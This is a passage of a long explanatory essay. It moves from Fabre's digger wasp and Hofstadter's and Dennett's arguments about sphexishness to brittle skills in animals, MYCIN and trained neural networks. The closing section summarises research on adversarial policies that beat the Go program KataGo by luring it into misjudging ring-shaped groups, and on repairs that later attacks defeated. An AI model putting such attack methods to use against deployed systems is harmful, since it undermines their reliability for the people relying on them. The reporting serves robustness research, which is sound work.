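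Forty visits at 0.005 each add up to 0.2, two-fifths of the loss the wasp is guarding against. That is a bad result for her, but natural selection acts on how a rule performs over many trips. Suppose that in the wild the prey shifts on one trip in twenty, and only once on that trip. A wasp that always looks before pulling the prey in would lose an average of 0.00025 per trip to extra visits, against a net gain of 0.005 from the first look. A mutant that could recognise a useless repeat would gain almost nothing. The loop could be a mistake and still last for millions of years, because so few wasps ever meet an experimenter like Fabre who keeps moving the prey.

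An experimenter would have to vary the possible reasons for the visit to show that going back in is a mistake. A wasp guarding against parasites should go in more often when flies are hovering nearby than when a screen keeps them out, and should stop sooner after several visits that find nothing. If she goes in just as often when the tunnel is clear, no parasites are nearby and she can turn around above ground, the visit serves no purpose there, even though it normally does. The published cricket tests did not vary these conditions. Fabre's white-edged Sphex is a more convincing case of error. She sealed her burrow after he had taken her locust away, and none of these explanations gives a reason to close an empty nest.

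### What wasps do with what they find

The best evidence about inspections comes from *A. pubescens*, the caterpillar hunter that Baerends called *A. campestris* and Teschner called *A. adriaansei*. Fabre's Sphex stocks a cell and seals it for good, but this species feeds each larva in stages (progressive provisioning). The mother puts one caterpillar in a burrow, lays an egg on it and closes the entrance. Two or three days later she returns without prey and looks inside. If all is well, she brings more caterpillars over the next few days and then closes the nest permanently.

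Baerends and his future wife tested whether this empty-handed visit was an inspection. They got wasps to use plaster nests, which let them count the caterpillars inside and change the number. A wasp adjusted what she brought to the size of the larva and the food it had left. She also retained the information from a single inspection, which affected her deliveries for the rest of that day and even the next.

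The visit studied with plaster nests differs from the one in the cricket test, where the wasp has just arrived with prey and stays inside for a few seconds. The plaster nests show that a digger wasp can use what she learns in a burrow, but not whether she learns anything on the short trip.

*Memory and the scheduling of parental care in an insect population in the wild* (Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster, *Current Biology*, 2025) examines how much such a mother can keep track of. Neuroscience News reprints the abstract in *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*. Females remembered the locations of up to nine nests at once, each with a single larva or egg. They fed their young in order of age without looking into every nest again, which makes the young less likely to starve.

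The nests were in bare sand, often among hundreds belonging to other females. According to the University of Exeter, only about 19 of 1,293 deliveries (1.5%) went to another female's nest. Brahambhatt (2025), in *Wasp Mums Keep Remarkable Mental To-Do List For Multiple Nests*, adds that the wasps still found their nests after researchers swapped the entrance plugs, so they were probably using landmarks. He also reports that mothers kept to age order in over 80% of cases. They were therefore much better at finding their own nests than at choosing which one to feed next. They fed their young out of order more often when they had more young to feed, or when a death had changed the sequence. A mother who found a dead larva laid a new egg and moved that nest to the back of the queue.

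The researchers also gave some nests a larger first caterpillar. Mothers waited longer before bringing more food to these nests, and started other offspring in the meantime. The Exeter statement and a University of Cambridge notice both quote Field as saying that the wasps remember what they have fed their young. According to the abstract, however, the mothers in this experiment decided by checking the larva again, not by remembering the first caterpillar.

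Field, Savill and Foster suspect that the reason was ecological and had little to do with poor memory. Mothers relied on memory when another look would have exposed the young to parasites, and looked again when the risk was lower, as we would expect from the inequality above. A wasp may not estimate the risk herself, because evolution could have given her a simple rule for each stage of the nest, such as "don't open it before the egg hatches".

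### Offering free caterpillars

In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) investigated what makes *A. pubescens* accept prey. On two heaths in Dorset, they put a paralysed caterpillar at the burrow entrance for each of 277 wasps, at the start or end of one stage of nesting.

| Stage of nesting | Accepted at the start | Accepted at the end |
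|---|---|---|
| Digging a new nest | 0 of 93 | 30 of 33 |
| Laying an egg | 7 of 12 | 29 of 30 |
| Inspecting | 3 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Bringing more food | 19 of 33 | 25 of 26 |

The digging wasps look very rigid. A wasp that stung the caterpillar and left it beside the entrance would have counted as accepting it, but none of the 93 did this. Once the burrow was ready, nearly all of them took the caterpillar in and laid an egg on it. This looks like one of Baerends' moods, in which taking prey is not yet an available action. Refusing is not necessarily stupid, since ants or flies might get to a caterpillar left outside while the wasp digs, but the wasps showed no sign of treating it as an opportunity.

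Before inspecting the burrow, 22 of 25 wasps ignored the caterpillar or dumped it about ten centimetres away. Just after an inspection, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it. Oi and colleagues conclude that whether a wasp accepts prey depends on what it has learned inside.

That may be true, but this experiment can't establish it, because the researchers did not change what the wasps found. A wasp with the fixed rule "inspect, then accept food" would produce the same figures whatever was in the burrow. The missing evidence comes from Baerends' plaster nests and the larger caterpillars in the 2025 study. In both cases researchers altered the contents, and the mothers' later behaviour changed to match. Oi and colleagues also note that they could not record the state of each wasp's other nests, which might have affected whether she wanted a caterpillar.

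The study also compared gene activity in the brains of 34 wasps. Genes linked to learning and memory were more active in the inspecting wasps than in the rest. But only four wasps were inspecting, and active memory genes do not show what a wasp remembers.

It would be rash to assume that Fabre's *Sphex* wasps can remember nine larvae, because their way of life does not require it. Rosenheim (2025) notes that entomologists have documented progressive provisioning in only a handful of *Ammophila* species, and that mothers more commonly bring all the food in one period, usually before the egg hatches. Evans (1965) found another exception in Wyoming, *Ammophila azteca*, which looks after several nests at once much as *A. pubescens* does.

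Adjusting the amount of food is probably much more widespread. *A. dysmica*, which Rosenheim watched in the Sierra Nevada, gives each larva only one or two caterpillars. Rosenheim found that a mother was more likely to add a second if the first was small or if the egg would produce a daughter, who needs more food. She was much less likely to add one if parasites had got in during the first delivery. He also cites an analysis of the wasps' family tree which concluded that the common ancestor of the family, which includes Sphex, already varied the number of prey in each nest.

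### Mistakes without an experimenter

These mothers also miss serious threats. In an experiment by Field and Brace, which Rosenheim describes, *A. pubescens* could not recognise newly deposited larvae of the parasitic fly *Metopia*. A day later, when the fly larvae had had time to kill the egg, the mother noticed that the nest had failed and abandoned it. Field and Brace (2004), in *Pre-social benefits of extended parental care*, count this as an advantage of coming back, because she can stop investing in a failed nest. But if she can't detect a danger until it has killed her young, inspecting early won't save them, however likely the danger is. The inequality must also include the chance that she will notice the danger while she can still act on it.

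Mothers also don't reliably notice another wasp's egg. Field and colleagues watched owners return to a rival's offspring in 28 nests, and in 17 of them the owner accepted it and went on to feed it. When the researchers then swapped offspring themselves, none of 8 mothers rejected a foreign one of the same age as her own, but 6 of 11 rejected one about two days younger. The mothers seem to notice when a larva is behind in its development, but not when it is another wasp's.

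Field and colleagues propose that the mothers fail to recognize intruders' eggs because evolution has left little difference to detect, rather than because their brains are too small. The eggs carry complex chemical coatings of a kind that other insects use for recognition. A female with a rare scent could pick out intruders' eggs more easily, but most females are also intruders, and other mothers could pick out her eggs more easily too. Rejecting an egg wastes more of the two females' combined effort than accepting it, so selection should remove the rare scents that would make recognition possible.

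Some of these disputes also become loops. Field, Savill and Foster (2023) recorded an owner and an intruder replacing each other's eggs up to eight times. Unlike the wasp in the cricket test, each is responding to a real change in the nest, but both still lose eggs in a long repetition.

Richard Dawkins and Jane Brockmann described another apparent mistake in *Do digger wasps commit the Concorde fallacy?* (1980). Two great golden diggers sometimes stock the same burrow, and they fight when they meet there. The winner keeps all the prey, whoever caught it, yet how long a wasp was prepared to fight depended on how much she had brought herself. People make a similar mistake when they keep paying for a failing project because of what they have already spent, as Britain and France did with the Concorde airliner. Dawkins and Brockmann suggested that the wasp may be unable to count the prey in the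 burrow, in which case her own past effort may be the best guide she has.

### A fixed order with choices in it

The wasp follows a largely fixed order of steps when nesting, but at some steps what she does next depends on what she has found or remembered. While digging, she refuses even a good caterpillar. A few days later, the same wasp may decide which of several larvae to feed, and how much, based on their ages and remaining food. This doesn't refute Wooldridge's comparison with a computer, since a program can also store a result and choose between actions. But *A. pubescens* clearly keeps a record of earlier inspections, which the wasp he described had no use for.

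Baerends and Teschner also sent this wasp back into her burrow as many as twenty times by moving her caterpillar. She can act on what she saw in a nest the day before, but seems unable to use the fact that she was in this one a few seconds ago. She may remember what her larvae need but nothing about the state of the tunnel, or she may need the trip for some other reason. Either way, an observer would badly underestimate her memory from the caterpillar experiment alone, and would not have predicted the twenty visits from seeing only the nine nests.

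## What did Hofstadter and Dennett conclude from the story?

Hofstadter and Dennett used the wasp to think about people. Hofstadter wanted to know what people have that the wasp lacks, and whether a machine could have it too. Dennett asked whether people differ from the wasp in kind and, if they don't, how anyone can be free or responsible. Some of their conclusions depend on what real wasps do, but most would hold even if the wasp Wooldridge described were imaginary.

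### Noticing sameness

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter allowed that the wasp's brain might contain rudimentary symbols, meaning internal states that stand for things and can trigger one another. But he thought she could not recognise several events as the same kind of thing and form a new symbol for it, or imagine what would happen if she did something else. A wasp with both abilities might class her last five trips into the burrow together as "going down because the cricket moved", imagine skipping the sixth, and see that nothing bad would follow.

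In a later essay, *On the Seeming Paradox of Mechanizing Creativity*, Hofstadter summed up the human advantage as a general sensitivity to patterns, including patterns nobody has prepared us for. He made this point in a sentence that kept repeating the word "unanticipated", then remarked that the reader had just noticed the repetition, a pattern neither genes nor schooling could have prepared anyone for. He imagined a "loop detector" that fires in people's heads when they start repeating themselves.

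Von Bülow (2004) points out in *Sphexishness and Capability* that the wasp can detect some changes. She notices when the cricket is out of place, and does not come up and make dragging movements at an empty threshold. Evolution prepared her for prey that shifts but not for a naturalist who moves it forty times, whereas on Hofstadter's account a person could deal with the naturalist without special preparation.

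Von Bülow also objects that some loops are useful. We breathe in and out all day and go to bed every night, and a creature that broke out of all its patterns would soon die. A creature must tell useful repetition from useless, and noticing sameness is only part of that.

### What watches the loop detector?

If a loop detector is itself a mechanism, it could get stuck too. Suppose an engineer gives the wasp a counter, so that she pulls the cricket straight in once she has found it moved the same way three times running. Fabre's trick no longer works if he always moves the cricket in the same direction. But an experimenter who works out the rule can repeatedly move it north twice and then south once, and the wasp will follow this longer loop for ever. The engineer can add another counter to catch the longer loop, but that counter also follows a rule that someone can find a way round, so each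 detector seems to need another to detect when it is stuck.

Hofstadter connected this problem with the halting problem, as M. P. Smith notes in *Sphexishness, Epistemic Bounds, and A Priori Psychology* (1986). The halting problem is the task of working out whether a computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose one could, and call it Judge. We could then write a second program, Contrary, that runs Judge on Contrary's own code, then runs for ever if Judge predicts it will stop and stops if Judge predicts it will run for ever. Judge is wrong about Contrary either way, so no such program can exist.

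The proof rules out a perfect detector, but a useful one is easy to build. A limit on the number of attempts ends any loop without predicting anything, though it also ends useful persistence. With a limit of three, Teschner's wasp number 91 would have given up before her successful seventh try.

This is why Hofstadter treated escaping from loops as a matter of degree. Von Bülow quotes his description of the ideal, an ability to "detect and terminate any and all patterned behavior". No mechanism can fully achieve this, and people don't either. Hofstadter's definition of consciousness as antisphexishness "to the highest possible degree" allows for this limit. The regress can therefore stop at detectors that are good enough for the life a creature leads, even if they are imperfect.

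That is a sensible reply to the regress, but it makes the definition of consciousness harder to accept. A program would be conscious to the extent that it was good at leaving loops, whether or not it felt anything. Someone who checks the stove for the tenth time, miserably aware of doing it, would count as less conscious because they couldn't stop.

Von Bülow's example is Otto, who is in love with Anna and repeatedly fails to telephone her. Otto knows how to dial and speak, so in one sense the call is easy. Von Bülow says Otto has the technical capability to call, meaning that he would succeed if he saw his situation in a suitable way. But Otto lacks practical capability, which a creature has if it would do the thing in at least some of a representative set of such situations. Von Bülow finds Otto's sphexishness interesting because Otto could learn but doesn't, and the wasp's boring because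 he believes she cannot learn from her mistake.

Von Bülow identifies his wasp as *Sphex ichneumoneus*, the great golden digger. Some of Brockmann's wasps, which were the same species, broke out of the routine, so by von Bülow's definition they were practically capable of escaping it.

### Mechanism and responsibility

Dennett first quoted Wooldridge in *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), an essay he later reprinted in *Brainstorms* (Dennett, 1981). We usually explain what people do by their beliefs and reasons, and we hold them responsible on that basis. The essay addresses an old worry that talk of reasons is mistaken if a scientist can explain the same movements by nerve signals alone. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre had suggested that a complete causal explanation leaves a system without the flexibility that rationality requires. Dennett thought this was partly true, and used the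 wasp to work out which part.

Dennett asks us to imagine that we are designing a wasp. We think of a situation that would defeat her, add a subroutine to deal with it, and repeat this for as long as we like. Eventually her behaviour becomes so astute that nobody would call it a tropism, an automatic response to a stimulus. Yet we have only added more subroutines of the same kind, and some further situation will always expose this. Dennett concludes that, in this extended sense, "any behavior controlled by a finite mechanism must be tropistic".

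Dennett concludes only that people are imperfectly rational, which should alarm nobody. He rejects both the inference that people aren't rational after all and the inference that they are rational and so cannot be mechanisms. People cite strokes of genius as evidence of an infinite mind, but there are a thousand blunders for each one, and only perfection would prove the point. We call the wasp "merely" mechanical because her program is short. The word "merely" would lose its force if a physiologist handed us twenty volumes of fine print describing one man's control system. Being a mechanism doesn't rule out being right, since a calculator whose wiring makes it display 108 may still have the sum right.

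Dennett argues that responsibility depends on how a cause works. If someone creeps up behind you and yells "Flinch, please!", you flinch, but you haven't obeyed a request, because the noise would have made you flinch whatever the words were. An argument also has physical effects on the listener's brain, but it produces them through the information the listener takes in. A creature can therefore be a mechanism and still be open to persuasion.

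Dennett imagines a man named Tom, whom a surgeon has caused to believe that he has an older brother in Cleveland. In one version, Tom is otherwise rational. Somebody asks the brother's name, Tom finds he has no memories to go with the belief, and he drops it. We would hold him responsible for anything rash he did before checking. In another version, Tom insists both that he is an only child and that he has a brother, and we excuse him as insane. In a third, he has a whole set of false memories that fit together so well that no reasonable person would discover the fraud, so we excuse him. Tom's brain is a mechanism in all three versions, but we judge him by whether he can examine his beliefs and whether he took reasonable care to do so.

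### How big can a finite mechanism be?

Smith, a computer scientist, largely rejects the step from "finite" to "tropistic", because human lives are finite too. He multiplies the number of nanoseconds in the longest human life by the number of cubic ångströms (an ångström is about the width of an atom) within thirty parsecs of Earth, and then by the number of physical states each tiny parcel of space and time could be in. The result is enormous but finite, so a finite mechanism could in principle contain a response for every situation a person might meet.

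Smith undercounts the possible situations, because a complete situation assigns a state to every parcel at once. There are about 10¹⁰³ parcels, so even with two states each, the number of complete situations would be 2 to the power 10¹⁰³. That number is still finite, so Smith's logical point holds, but no brain or machine made of atoms could store a list that long. Smith himself says that Dennett should have written about physically feasible mechanisms.

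In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes argued that a machine might do some things better than we do but would fail at others, revealing that it acted without understanding. Reason, he wrote, is "a universal instrument which can be used in all kinds of situations", whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought a machine with enough parts was impossible for all practical purposes, though not inconceivable. He applied the same reasoning to animals. If an animal's special skill came from intelligence, it should outdo us at everything. Since it is useless outside its speciality, Descartes thought nature must be acting in it mechanically. Smith reads this as the claim that animal cunning is sphexishness, made more than three hundred years before the word existed.

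A mechanism doesn't need a separate part for every action, however. Smith points out that a system with a few basic responses can combine them into sequences of any length. Twenty basic actions give about ten trillion sequences of ten. A child who knows how to multiply doesn't need a stored answer for 13 × 12, and a general-purpose computer can carry out any procedure someone can spell out for it, given enough time and memory. Such a machine, which Descartes could not have known of, is a universal instrument of a sort, but that doesn't guarantee it will select the right procedure.

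Dennett's conclusion has better support than the argument from finiteness. He says that designers could guarantee the right response to a limited number of inputs if each input had a fixed significance. But a cricket moved by an ant may look the same as one moved by a naturalist, and the wasp should look inside her burrow in only one of these cases. She can't respond differently to situations that look the same to her, however long her list of responses is. An immaterial mind that learned about the world through the same eyes would have the same trouble, so this limit doesn't come from being a machine.

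### The fear in *Elbow Room*

Dennett came back to the wasp in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book on free will. Keijzer describes how he used Hofstadter's new word to name a common fear, that we too may be sphexish and only seem to be free. Richard Double devoted an article in the journal *Analysis* to it, *Fear of Sphexishness* (1988). Dennett's argument, as Smith sets it out, runs as follows:

1. To avoid sphexishness, a creature must respond to what things mean.
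2. A physical system can respond only to form.
3. Form does not determine meaning.
4. Human minds are physical systems.
5. Therefore human minds cannot avoid sphexishness.

Smith finds every premise open to dispute. A creature would probably have to respond to meaning to escape every possible trap. "Meaning" here includes evidence as well as language, so a moved cricket means to the wasp whatever it indicates, such as an ant, a slope or an experimenter. But a wasp can escape a single trap without responding to meaning. She can leave the loop without weighing any evidence if her urge to inspect wears off or if she has a counter that limits repetitions.

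A smoke alarm illustrates the claim that physical systems respond only to form. It responds to particles in the air, not to danger, which is why burnt toast sets it off. Dennett thinks the same is true of the parts of a brain, which react to the physical properties of the signals that reach them and cannot react directly to what the signals are about. Smith complains that "form" in this sense has nothing to do with grammar and seems to mean whatever is physical. If so, the claim is hard to deny but doesn't tell us much.

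The form of words plainly doesn't determine their meaning. "It's cold in here" may be a remark or a request to shut the window, depending on who says it and where. But Smith asks why form shouldn't determine meaning if it includes everything physical. Smoke means fire because of the way things burn, which is a physical fact. The argument therefore proves nothing, because one premise is true only if "form" is used broadly and the other only if it is used narrowly.

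The argument can be repaired by taking "form" to mean the physical events inside a creature and at its sense organs. A brain can respond only to those events, and they don't establish what is happening in the outside world. The repaired argument has a much weaker conclusion, that no creature can be sure of responding correctly to everything. "Cannot avoid sphexishness" then means only that there is some situation in which we would respond wrongly.

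Smith also considers a mathematical version. We can number all the possible sentences in a finite alphabet as 1, 2, 3 and so on, but we cannot number all the real numbers. Most real numbers therefore have no sentence that picks them out, and a mind that thought in sentences could never think of them individually. Smith grants this, but argues that a missing thought would make us sphexish only if we needed it to act well, and he sees no reason to expect that we do.

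The remaining premise is that minds are physical. Smith points out that for centuries people reasoned in the opposite direction. They believed that any material thing must have limited understanding and that human understanding has no such limit, so they concluded that the mind is not material. Dennett shares the first belief but accepts that human understanding is limited.

Dennett doesn't think the story should frighten us, because in his view the freedom worth wanting doesn't require perfection. *An overview of my work in philosophy* (2010) explains that a brain can only approximate the response to meaning that we take for granted when we talk about minds. Over the long run, though, evolution can design brains that do the right thing, from the point of view of meaning, with high reliability. Dennett calls them "syntactic engines that can mimic the competence of semantic engines", meaning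 machines that work on form but get roughly the same results as a machine working on meaning would.

### Can form produce any meaning at all?

Howard Robinson and Edward Feser, two philosophers who reject physicalism, argue that a system that works on form alone can't even approximate meaning, because it has no meaning at all, not even a little or an imperfect kind. Feser compares it with stage blood, since no amount of ketchup adds up to a little real blood. He also thinks Dennett has the order of explanation backwards. In Feser's view, we can avoid loops because we have concepts; we don't infer that we probably have concepts from watching ourselves avoid loops.

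Some of this doesn't apply to Dennett, who claimed that brains approximate the *competence* of a meaning-driven system, which is a matter of what the system does. Ketchup can't carry oxygen, but a pump can do the work of a heart without being made of muscle. In a thought experiment from his *Intuition Pumps* (2013), a wire connects two computers. Pressing one button on the sending machine always turns on a red light at the other end, and pressing the other button always turns on a green one. Scientists can trace every electrical step and still not see what the signals for red have in common, because each one is a different string of digits. The lights are consistent because one button sends true statements, the other sends false ones, and the receiving machine checks each statement against its own store of facts. Both machines respond only to the form of the signals, but the simplest description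 of what they do is in terms of truth.

Critics reply that the machines' designers supplied the meaning. Dennett answers that natural selection designed us too, and that our meanings are no more original than the machines'. In *Brainstorms*, he proposes that something believes that snow is white if attributing that belief to it lets us predict what it does. He admits this looks circular, but defends it by comparison with computers, where we accept that two very different machines are in "the same state" because one scheme of description lets us predict both.

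Feser also replies that attributing a belief is itself an act with meaning, so somebody has to mean something before anyone can attribute beliefs. This is a serious difficulty if beliefs exist only when someone interprets them, but less so if the attribution would work whether or not anyone made it, as a map of an empty island would be accurate if someone drew it. Beyond this point the two sides don't share a standard of proof, so more facts about wasps would not settle the dispute. Feser takes it as certain, before any theory, that we have concepts in a sense that no amount of successful behaviour could add up to. Dennett thinks that meaning comes in degrees, like baldness, and that this certainty comes from treating meaning as all or nothing.

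### Competence without comprehension

In his later work Dennett put the point more positively. He took it from Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin who complained in 1868 that on Darwin's theory one can make a perfect and beautiful machine although "it is not requisite to know how to make it". MacKenzie meant this to show that the theory was absurd. Philosophy Now's *Intuition Pumps by Daniel C Dennett*, a review of the 2013 book, reports that Dennett replied "Exactly". Natural selection produced eyes and wings without understanding optics or flight. Dennett added that Turing showed the same for arithmetic, since a computer can add without knowing what a number is.

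Dennett's idea of competence without comprehension is that competence usually comes first, and that many lesser competences gradually build up comprehension, where it exists at all. We tend to assume the reverse, that a creature does something well because it understands what it is doing. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch. That is a good reason to leap, but neither the gazelle nor natural selection has to have thought of it. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales". Fabre's wasp has one for stinging a cricket near the nerve centres that control its legs, though she knows nothing of anatomy.

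This brought Dennett into conflict with John Searle, who had imagined a man in a room who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book. Searle argued that a computer running a program doesn't understand either. In an address that Information Philosopher reproduces, Dennett compares this argument to a creationist leaflet's question about whether the reader knows of any building without a builder or any car without a maker. He thinks both rely on our inability to imagine the alternative. The comparison is a fair warning about intuitions, but it doesn't refute Searle. Darwin answered the intuition about builders with a worked-out process and a great deal of evidence, and a theory of how comprehension grows out of competence would need both too.

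Competence without comprehension is easy to confuse with sphexishness, but rigidity and lack of understanding can occur separately. *Ammophila pubescens* is flexible in how she feeds her larvae, but she may have no idea why they need feeding. Otto understands his situation perfectly and still can't pick up the telephone. So whether a creature escapes a loop doesn't show how much it understands.

### Do the arguments need a real wasp?

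Forty years after he first quoted Wooldridge, Dennett conceded in *Intuition Pumps* that the standard account is oversimplified and that the wasp is not quite as stupid as it suggests. How much this weakens his conclusions depends on what he and Hofstadter had used the wasp to show.

Dennett's essay on responsibility does not depend on the story being accurate. Its wasp designers start with a rigid insect and improve her, and an invented insect would work just as well. If anything, the real wasps that broke out of the routine support Dennett's argument, because a wasp that gives up after four trials is as much a mechanism as one that never does. The argument in *Elbow Room* is also about form and meaning, and none of its premises is about an insect.

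Hofstadter's shock at the anecdote depends on the facts, because he was shocked that a *living* creature's thoughtful-looking behaviour had turned out to be mechanical. One well-attested case would justify that shock, and Fabre's persistent wasp may be one. Hofstadter's contrast between insects and people needs much more evidence. If some wasps leave the loop after a few rounds, he would have to show that they do so without anything like a sensitivity to patterns, and no one has shown this.

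The passage most open to criticism is one Keijzer quotes from Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* (2003). Dennett is discussing models in which each individual cooperates or cheats for life and can't learn new tricks. He says this is not much of an oversimplification for insects, whose routines are "relatively rigid and tropistic". The claim covers insects in general, with the Sphex as their representative, and it is doubtful even for digger wasps.

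Dennett's own view of philosophy makes it awkward to defend his wasp as just an illustration. Williams and Barwich's *Science as Intuition Pump* describes his method as testing philosophers' concepts and intuitions against empirical findings and adjusting them. He also advised readers to "turn the knobs" on any thought experiment, changing the details to see whether the intuition survives. If Wooldridge had written that the wasp inspected her burrow four times and then dragged the cricket in, Dennett's argument about finite mechanisms would be just as good, but far fewer readers would have felt that the wasp was a machine that only seemed to think.

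## What makes a skill work only in its usual setting, and how can that be tested?

The designers in Dennett's thought experiment can always find another situation that defeats their improved wasp. A good way to look for one is to ask which cue she relies on. Fabre's wasp inspects her burrow when she arrives at the entrance with a cricket. Ordinarily, this means she has been away hunting and hasn't looked inside since. When Fabre moved the cricket, the wasp brought it back to the entrance only seconds after looking inside.

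A skill is niche-bound if it relies on a cue that correlates with success in the usual setting, and fails when that correlation no longer holds. Its niche is the range of conditions in which the correlation holds. A single failure doesn't show that a skill is niche-bound, because the task may have got harder. A tester has to identify the cue and show that behaviour follows the cue rather than what it usually indicates.

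### Evolutionary traps

A change in an animal's surroundings can separate the cue it uses to make a decision from the outcome that normally follows. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, call this an evolutionary trap. People often cause these traps by altering a habitat faster than the animals can adapt. A population can die out if its numbers fall too low before it adapts.

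Mayflies, for example, find water by its reflection, which is strongly horizontally polarised (the light waves vibrate mostly in the horizontal direction). Asphalt roads can reflect light in the same way, and Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues (2017), in *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light Pollution?*, describe how this deceives the creek-dwelling mayfly *Ephemera danica*. For most of the species' history, a mayfly that followed polarised light would have found water. The insect is unimpaired and sees as well over the road as over the creek.

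People who know which cue an animal relies on can also set such traps on purpose, by supplying the cue without the benefit. Robertson and colleagues (2017) reviewed the use of these traps against pests and found them effective and highly specific to the target species.

### A medical program that didn't know its limits

MYCIN, an early artificial intelligence program from the 1970s, is a similar case. It advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Doctors answered its questions about symptoms and laboratory results, and it matched their answers against a set of rules to recommend antibiotics. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that when doctors used it as intended, it scored better than medical students and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease.

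McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called programs like MYCIN "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually didn't recognise their own limits. For a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. That would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. The word "brittle" now usually means that performance drops sharply after a small departure from the usual conditions.

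For the infections MYCIN was built to treat, the main task is choosing a drug that kills the bacteria. Cholera, however, kills through fluid loss while the drug is still working. McCarthy points out that MYCIN did not predict the effects of treatment, and that nobody had a convenient way to represent two simultaneous processes. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered those effects, but the program contained only their conclusions.

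If a user entered a bacterium MYCIN had no record of, it stopped and replied "unrecognized response". Entering cholera was more dangerous because MYCIN accepted the name and carried on. McCarthy adds that a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea, so in practice the program's usual setting included a user with common sense.

### Shortcuts in trained networks

A neural network learns rules from examples, and they may not be the rules its developers wanted. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under different conditions, where the intended rule would still work.

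Researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to tell the shapes apart by where they appeared.

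At least three rules fit the training pictures: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More pictures of the same sort could not distinguish these rules, and nothing in the pictures shows that shape is the one that matters. Which rule a network learns must therefore depend on something besides the data, such as the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have used position as a shortcut.

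Large networks do the same with real photographs and scans. Some recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

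Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle colour differences, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and their skill disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story comes from a personal communication in the early 1990s, so it deserves some of the caution that Wooldridge's readers should have shown.

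They conclude from such cases that a network should not be credited with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain its behaviour. They adapted this rule from Lloyd Morgan, the psychologist who had relayed Fabre's report of forty repetitions. The rule guards against overestimating a network but not against underestimating it. A shortcut is an adequate explanation only if it accounts for the network's successes as well as its failures, and testers often check only the failures.

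### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

One example comes from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling all of its "liberties", the empty points next to it.

KataGo is a program written by David Wu that plays Go far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. This worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all, and a hand-written rule stopped it. They then trained another adversary against a version with that rule.

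The new adversary lures KataGo into building a group that closes into a ring, and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Yet amateurs beat the adversary. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

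People can use the strategy too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

Wu offered an explanation in comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay. One way to count a group's liberties is to list every empty point beside it. Another is to pass running totals from stone to stone and add them up. The two methods agree if the group branches like a tree. If it forms a large ring, the same points can be counted again as the totals travel round, so a ring with eight liberties might seem to have sixteen. Wu suspected that KataGo had learned something like the second method, because it is simpler and because vulnerable large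 rings probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. He was over 70% confident in the general idea. When he edited a position to break the ring but left the inner stones surrounded, KataGo no longer misjudged it, which is good evidence that the ring itself is what matters.

### What the repairs achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its practice games from positions with rings already on the board. This stopped the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a repaired network.

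Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. Both kinds of extra training produced networks that resisted the old attack, but new attacks beat them. The table also includes results from the project's pages, *Beyond the Board* and *Iterated adversarial training*.

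| Repaired network | New attack | Attacker's wins, by positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Revised ring attack | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker that had not taken part | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |

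The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks. This weakens the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution, but not his point that large rings are rare. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that practises only against itself may seldom encounter the positions it handles badly. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining convolution with a transformer greatly reduced the original adversary's success rate, which had averaged about 70%. But KataGo's developers had also stopped the original adversary, and later adversaries still beat the program.

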